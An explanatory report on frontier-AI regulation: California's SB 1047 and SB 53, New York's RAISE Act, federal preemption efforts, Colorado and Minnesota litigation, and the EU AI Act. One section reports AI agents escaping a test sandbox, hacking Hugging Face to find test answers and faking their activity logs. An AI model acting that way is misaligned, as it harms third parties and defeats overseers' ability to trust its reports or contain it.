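California was a natural place for safety groups to seek binding rules on frontier models. It was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024). The groups sponsored a strict bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 they won a weaker law, and New York and Illinois have since adopted much of it.

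### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they proposed it or lead the lobbying for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers would have had to find out whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo an outside audit every year, keep a kill switch and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*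 (2024) adds that developers would have sent their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would not have let people injured by a model sue under it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Eight members of Congress from California wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

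The legislature passed it anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give people a "false sense of security". This cannot be his whole reason, since the law he signed a year later puts its main duties on an even smaller group of companies. The main difference is that the later law requires less of them than SB 1047 would have.

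### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The sponsors promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on legislation. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a narrower bill, around the report's recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the rewritten bill with the Secure AI Project.

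The industry resisted less this time. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta called it a step in the right direction, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom in August asking California not to duplicate the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which the company had just said it would sign.

Legislators still cut back the bill late in the session. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and excused misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blames technology industry lobbying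 for weakening the law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in Joe Biden's executive order, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish a report on each new model before releasing it, describing its intended uses and limits. One whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer", and has further duties:

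- It must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally. These stay confidential.

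All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

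Companies may not punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises this narrowing.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's duties on companies, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the law created no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's kill switch and compulsory audits.

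### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, wrote the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

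Hochul signed the amendments, which brought the act close to SB 53, on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that legislators adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Following California's compromise therefore weakened New York's law.

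New York's law is still stricter than California's in two respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have required. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can write detailed rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state attorney general seeks the penalties.

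| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | RAISE Act (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | developers with such a model, by operations alone, and over $500 million in yearly revenue | same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | write it, follow it, send it to the attorney general | publish it and follow it | publish it and follow it |
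| Yearly outside audit | yes | no | no |
| Kill switch | yes | no | no |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The size of the fine

OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, it would take in enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 in about 13 minutes, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation in 40 minutes. By comparison, the Illinois settlement over Facebook's face scans equaled almost three days of Facebook's revenue.

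A company considering skipping a safeguard would compare the safeguard's cost with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose a safety test delays a release by a day, and the delay costs OpenAI 2 per cent of that day's revenue, or about $2.2 million. Skipping the test would be cheaper even if the state were certain to catch the company and impose the maximum fine. If the chance of paying it were one in four, the expected fine would be $250,000, about a ninth of the cost of the delay.

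The size of the penalty would depend heavily on how a court counts violations, as it did for White Castle's fingerprint scans in Illinois. No court has ruled on how to count them under SB 53. At one chance in four, the attorney general would have to prove nine violations to match the $2.2 million.

Besides the fine, a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could deter violations, since it could put off customers and help other people who sue the company. But SB 1047's penalties would have been much larger. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, although only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

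### What the law added to existing practice

The best-known AI companies had published safety frameworks before any state required one. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar documents by 2024. Requiring these companies to publish a framework therefore did not make them do anything new.

SB 53 did add some disclosure. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its older policy as a separate voluntary document. Companies also have to give the state information about their unreleased models for the first time. Wiener's office points out that California makes companies publish their plans, while European law has them submit the plans privately to an agency.

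The larger change was that a company now risks a legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, where before it risked only embarrassment. But the law requires a company to keep whatever promises its framework contains, and the company can change the framework. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the Future of Life Institute had found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakening or abandoning promises to pause development at certain danger points. Competition alone could explain this, but SB 53 did not prevent it and gives companies a reason to promise less.

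### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of California's law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards the framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

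OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. After reading the documents, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

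Even on OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model did not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 since. A case would be hard to win because OpenAI wrote the rule it is accused of breaking, and because the late amendment on good-faith statements protects a company that reasonably misdescribes its own compliance.

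### The hack that the state did not count

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm to people: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk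 of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

According to the evaluation group METR, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which might seem to fit the fourth kind of incident. But nobody was killed or injured, and KQED reads the exception for tests as covering what OpenAI was doing. The late amendment that limited some incidents to those that cause harm probably also narrowed what OpenAI had to report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that none of these events triggered the law.

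Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't see the reports, so they can't settle the question before the first summaries appear in 2027. The public learned about the escapes of 2026 from the companies, their victims, journalists and investigators, not through SB 53. When the attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

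No independent auditor checks compliance with SB 53. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They examined an 18-day period that ended on 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to judge whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate. SB 1047 would have required an annual audit whether or not OpenAI invited one.

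On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to secure their models better and to monitor them during training and testing for attempts to break into other companies' systems. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules could form a "moat" against smaller rivals but might also be necessary.

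OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that month. The pause followed the attack and the company's own alarm about its models, and SB 53 did not require it.

### Was the compromise worth it?

Wiener defends the deal as the best he could get. He told KQED that he and the governor had produced a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who later joined OpenAI, called SB 53 "a victory for reasonable voices" before it passed. Supporters of a narrow law also defend disclosure on its merits. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future rules without freezing the technology, and the Reason Foundation prefers rules based on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks.

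Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, sums up the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", tell the truth about it and don't break it. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. Wiener now believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed it, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still wants federal regulation instead.

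If SB 53 is meant to gather evidence about AI risks, as its supporters argue, it should have captured the 2026 escapes, which were the most informative failures of its first year. It did not, because of how it defines an incident. Legislators can fix that definition without bringing back kill switches, and the law requires the state to review it every year. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call SB 53 a "critical first step" but say that California must get enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity to test models. Some of the group have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

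So far, SB 53 has brought more disclosure and some compliance costs, but there is no clear case of a company building or releasing a model differently because of it. Advocacy helped produce the law, since safety groups sponsored both SB 53 and SB 1047, and SB 1047 prompted the expert report behind SB 53. Companies also helped shape the law, which lacks the provisions they resisted most.

### Other states

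The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) counts three states with laws on frontier models: California, New York and Illinois. The count leaves out Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee, where Encode and the Secure AI Project had backed bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. States have also passed many laws on particular uses of AI, such as Colorado's act on discrimination by automated systems and Minnesota's law on AI-made images.

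Illinois went further than California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of each developer's safety practices (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). This was one of the main duties that California had dropped. OpenAI supported SB 315, although it had fought California's SB 1047.

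California also moved towards audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two bills from the 2026 session, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a system of state-recognised AI auditors, as Connecticut and Virginia had already done. A third, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. It also lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, sue the company, a right that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives to people harmed by a frontier model.

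## The federal effort to override state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

While safety groups were winning laws in California and New York, Republicans in Congress and the White House were trying to stop states from enforcing such laws. The House passed a ban as part of a budget bill in 2025, but the Senate removed it, and an attempt to add a similar measure to the defence bill failed. Donald Trump then turned to an executive order, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a set of recommendations to Congress. By the end of November 2026 none of this had produced a court ruling against a state AI law, but it had affected what some states did.

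### Two attempts in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing nearly any law regulating AI for ten years. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes. But a budget bill can contain only measures that affect federal money, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on new broadband grants. They also cut it to five years, renamed it a "temporary pause" and exempted "generally applicable" laws, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts.

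That exemption would have been hard to apply. A generally applicable law doesn't single out AI, so the exemption probably would not have covered California's SB 53. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is a harder case. It protects musicians from copies of their voices made with any technology, but legislators passed it because of AI. The institute, which studies AI law, found no precedent showing how a judge would classify it.

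The Tennessee law mattered because Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from the state, held up the ban. She agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, then rejected it because she thought it left children and musicians exposed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

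Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the ban. Child safety groups, unions, musicians and AI safety groups opposed it too. The vote against the ban was larger than this coalition's actual support, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

On 20 November Republicans tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, and Congress left the measure out, according to JD Supra's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*. Outside a budget bill, Republicans needed the votes of seven Democratic senators, and they had offered no federal AI rules in return for overriding the states' rules.

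Supporters of preemption argue that states could overregulate a young industry and that bad early rules are hard to undo. The Institute for Law & AI accepts both points and thinks that Washington would ideally regulate frontier models, because companies sell them nationwide. But it objects to settling the division of power between Washington and the states in advance. Towns were the first to regulate electricity companies, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress claimed interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after courts had ruled that states could not regulate them. Congress has also overridden states to deregulate. In 1978 it barred them from controlling airline fares and routes, but unlike the 2025 ban, that law had limits and left in place state laws on lost luggage and airport zoning.

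### What an executive order can do

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to federal broadband money left over after they had paid for their networks. Trump also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.

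The order could not displace a state law by itself, because an executive order instructs federal officials and doesn't bind states. Preemption requires a federal statute or an agency rule authorized by Congress. A statute can preempt state law expressly, as the moratorium would have done. It can also do so by implication, when federal rules leave states no room to regulate or when state law conflicts with federal law or obstructs it. Judges decide whether this has happened. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the government had little basis for claiming an implied conflict. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had faced a similar problem in 2019, when an appeals court struck down its ban on state net neutrality rules.

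Four days after the order, Alan Butler, the president of the privacy group EPIC, likewise wrote that the U.S. president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

The government therefore needed other legal ways to override state AI laws. Even without a federal AI statute, it could argue that a state law violates the Constitution, for example by limiting speech or treating people unequally. It could withhold money, although courts expect Congress to state the conditions on a grant clearly, and senators had just refused to attach a condition concerning state AI laws. Or it could claim that the FTC's existing statute conflicts with those laws. It also sought action from the FCC, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to that agency in protest.

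On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", acknowledging that it needed a statute. The same day, EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that suppress accuracy in AI systems. According to the draft, federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI act where the two conflict.

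Suppose a company sells a model that scores loan applicants, and a state requires it to make sure the scores don't disadvantage one race. The company adjusts the scores, but its customers still believe they are getting the most accurate ones available. On the FTC's theory, the company has deceived its customers, so the state has forced it to violate the federal ban on deception, and the state law must give way. The theory's weakness is that the company could obey both laws by telling customers about the adjustment.

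Critics with very different politics rejected the argument. The International Center for Law & Economics, which usually favours light regulation, told the FTC that implied preemption fits the agency's statute poorly and that the draft discussed it so briefly that it could mislead courts. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank often sceptical of technology regulation, had pointed out in March that no court appeared to have decided any of the FTC's AI consumer protection cases on the merits. The agency's earlier policy statements had summarised settled law, but there was none on this subject. A writer at Tech Policy Press (2026) noted that the draft made a fairly aggressive claim about the FTC's own power over AI models while barely arguing that companies could ignore state laws. AI companies could therefore end up with more regulation than before.

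A group of state attorneys general (2026) urged the FTC to drop the statement because it wrongly assumes that a model's unadjusted outputs are neutral and reliable. EPIC (2026) argued on 31 July that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In the 1980s, state officials took up complaints about advertising when the FTC lost interest, but in 2026 the agency was trying to keep states out of AI regulation, where it had few rules of its own.

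The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would only give the agency's reading of the law, which judges could reject.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people, such as those on hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime" and soon formed a group to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, also a Democrat, asked the legislature to delay the law. In August legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026 without changing the law's duties. Polis's working group published a replacement in March 2026, and his office said that industry and consumer advocates supported it, according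 to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Three weeks later, on 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser. It argued that building a model is expression, because developers choose its training data, instructions and limits, and that Colorado was forcing its own views into xAI's chatbot, Grok. It also objected that the law applied to companies with no office in the state, and claimed violations of the constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection.

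The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with only an equal protection claim. It alleged that the law, by making companies prevent unintentional differences in results between races or sexes, would lead them to treat people differently because of race or sex (Justice Department, 2026). It also attacked an exemption for AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", since the same conduct could be legal or illegal depending on whom it favoured. The choice of claim had a practical advantage because the Civil Rights Act gives the federal government a right to join an equal protection case once the attorney general certifies that the case is important, as Cole explains in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. The judge let the department join the same day.

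Weiser did not oppose this and agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to freeze enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it two days later, and the old act never took effect.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act, from January 2027 |
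|---|---|---|
| Covers AI that is | a "substantial factor" in an important decision | a material influence on an important decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | reasonable care by developers and by companies using the system | none; existing discrimination law applies, and courts divide liability by fault |
| Risk management and impact assessments | yes | no |
| Notice to people before use | yes | yes |
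| After a decision against someone | reasons, correction of data, appeal to a human where feasible | explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | attorney general only | attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem until 2030 |

Under Colorado's rewritten law, a person rejected for a job by an AI system keeps most of the rights that the old act promised. The main loss is the requirement that companies check beforehand whether their systems discriminate. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticised the rewrite for removing "many important safety and testing requirements". The Colorado Sun (2026) described it as a compromise that watered down the law and delayed it again.

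The lawsuit over Colorado's act most likely added urgency to a rewrite that state politicians and companies already wanted. Polis had wanted a weaker law since 2024, and his draft already dropped the duty and the exemption that the Justice Department went on to attack. Weiser had called the act "really problematic" in August 2025, before the task force existed. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists xAI's suit and industry pressure among the reasons for the rewrite. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the administration's campaign against state laws as part of the background, along with a European decision to delay the EU's own AI rules.

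The freeze on enforcement is easier to credit to the suit, and it also covers the new law. The order in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* bars Weiser from investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after Weiser finishes writing rules for the law, which are due by 1 January 2027, and it had not filed by mid-November. Individuals can't sue under the new act, so it could take effect in January with nobody able to enforce it.

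### Minnesota's ban on nudification software

Minnesota legislators passed a ban on "nudification" software in May 2026 by a combined vote of 197 to 1. From 1 August, it barred anyone who runs a website, app or program from letting users make realistic images that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo of an identifiable person. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, within 11 days of getting a new image editor.

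xAI sued Keith Ellison, the attorney general, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It said the ban was so broad that it violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It also complained that a company would be liable whether or not it knew what a user had made, and said that its own policies already forbade such images. The Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August. As Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, it took no side on whether to block the law, but it argued that the ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

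Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before trial, denying xAI an emergency order on 31 July and a longer injunction on 4 September. He ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. If the company had truly feared harm that a later ruling could not repair, he reasoned, it would have sued sooner. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest strongly favoured the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, which judges also consider in such requests. He therefore left open whether the ban is constitutional.

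xAI appealed at once. Frank refused on 9 September to suspend the law in the meantime, according to Miller (2026) in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, did suspend it, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts usually treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable, which may explain why the judges gave less weight to xAI's delay. In February the same court had refused to block another Minnesota law, on deepfakes in elections, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

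The October order is the closest opponents of state AI laws have come to winning in court. It is temporary, and xAI won it on free speech grounds, not federal preemption. The free speech argument also has some support from people who dislike the company. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, wants neither side to win, but he objects in *Judge To xAI* (2026) that Minnesota did not aim its law narrowly at nudification apps.

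The ban affected xAI while it was in force. The company told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota for fear of fines, according to MPR News (2026). It did not plan to do the same in states without such a law, which is good evidence that the ban constrained it. But xAI could confine the change to one state, which limits what a single state can achieve. AT&T, by contrast, ended its free video data nationwide because of California's net neutrality law. Since October, xAI has had no legal reason to keep the change in Minnesota either.

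### Effects outside the courtroom

Supporters of preemption can gain from a lawsuit before it is decided. Colorado's attorney general stopped enforcing a law before any judge had considered its merits, and companies there have avoided the cost of testing their systems for discrimination. In February 2026 the White House also told Republican leaders in Utah that it opposed a frontier-model bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, and the bill did not pass. Other legislators may have decided not to introduce bills, though it is hard to know how many.

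The pressure worked best where state leaders already had doubts or belonged to the president's party. Other states went ahead with their laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order. California's SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after Trump created a task force to challenge laws like it. Minnesota passed its ban five months after the order, and in July Illinois adopted a frontier law stricter than California's. Some of these states weakened their bills during the same period, but New York's governor cited vagueness, and California had made its cuts before the order.

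The federal effort also united Republican and Democratic attorneys general, who opposed the moratorium, the defence bill measure and the FCC's plans. They had good reason to, since they would enforce the laws at risk. Meyer's argument that well-established groups mobilise when officials threaten to exclude them fits state officials too. The moratorium would have taken away part of the states' long-held power to protect consumers.

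AI safety groups gained powerful allies this way, but only in keeping states free to act. The allies disagreed about what states should do. Colorado's Democratic leaders wanted a weaker law, while Fiefia, a Republican, wanted a new one. Signing a letter against preemption did not commit an attorney general to supporting audits or safety plans.

In 2025 Republicans proposed to remove the states' AI rules without replacing them. After that proposal failed, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that any new moratorium would need to come with real federal rules to have a realistic chance of passing. By the summer of 2026 the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, combined limits on state laws with federal duties for AI developers.

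## European regulators and technical standards from 2021 to 2026

Congress can override state AI laws but not the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. American safety groups were already lobbying on the Act in 2021, two years before officials in Washington began to listen to them and four years before they stopped, so the groups did not go to Brussels because they had lost access at home. Since 2025, though, the Act has offered them a public authority with the legal power to demand information about frontier models, which Washington no longer has.

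### The fight over general-purpose models

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that sorted AI systems by their purpose. Systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing would count as "high-risk", and their makers would have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people could oversee the systems. The proposal left out general-purpose models, which have no single purpose, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied to include them. If a small company built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3, the proposal would have put the duties on that company, although only OpenAI could retrain the model.

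Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the duties to stay with whoever put a model to a risky use. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. ChatGPT weakened this position, because millions of people were now using a general-purpose model without another company in between. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on model developers.

The most serious opposition then came from European governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. After three days of talks in December, negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding duties, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

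- Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
- Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations of training, a tenth of the threshold in Joe Biden's order and California's SB 53.

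The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks in the second group. The Future of Life Institute was arguing for these duties before most legislators had heard of general-purpose models, so safety groups can claim some of the credit, though ChatGPT probably did more to persuade legislators.

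The duties begin in stages, and a 2026 amendment known as the "digital omnibus" changed several of the dates.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly sales |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | unchanged | €15 million or 3% |
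| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | not in the Act | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

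### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties on general-purpose models in a few paragraphs, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. About a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society commented on the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained that the big developers had their own workshops with the drafters.

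The final version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter asks developers to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model, admit outside evaluators and report incidents by fixed deadlines. Developers must also decide who oversees, owns and monitors risk and who independently checks the work, and give those people enough money, staff and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

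Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

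For companies that already had safety frameworks, the Code mainly added reports to a regulator that can check them. The training data summary required by the Act is a clearer case of disclosure, since developers had become more secretive about their data. There is still no clear example of a company building a frontier model differently because of the Code.

### First enforcement

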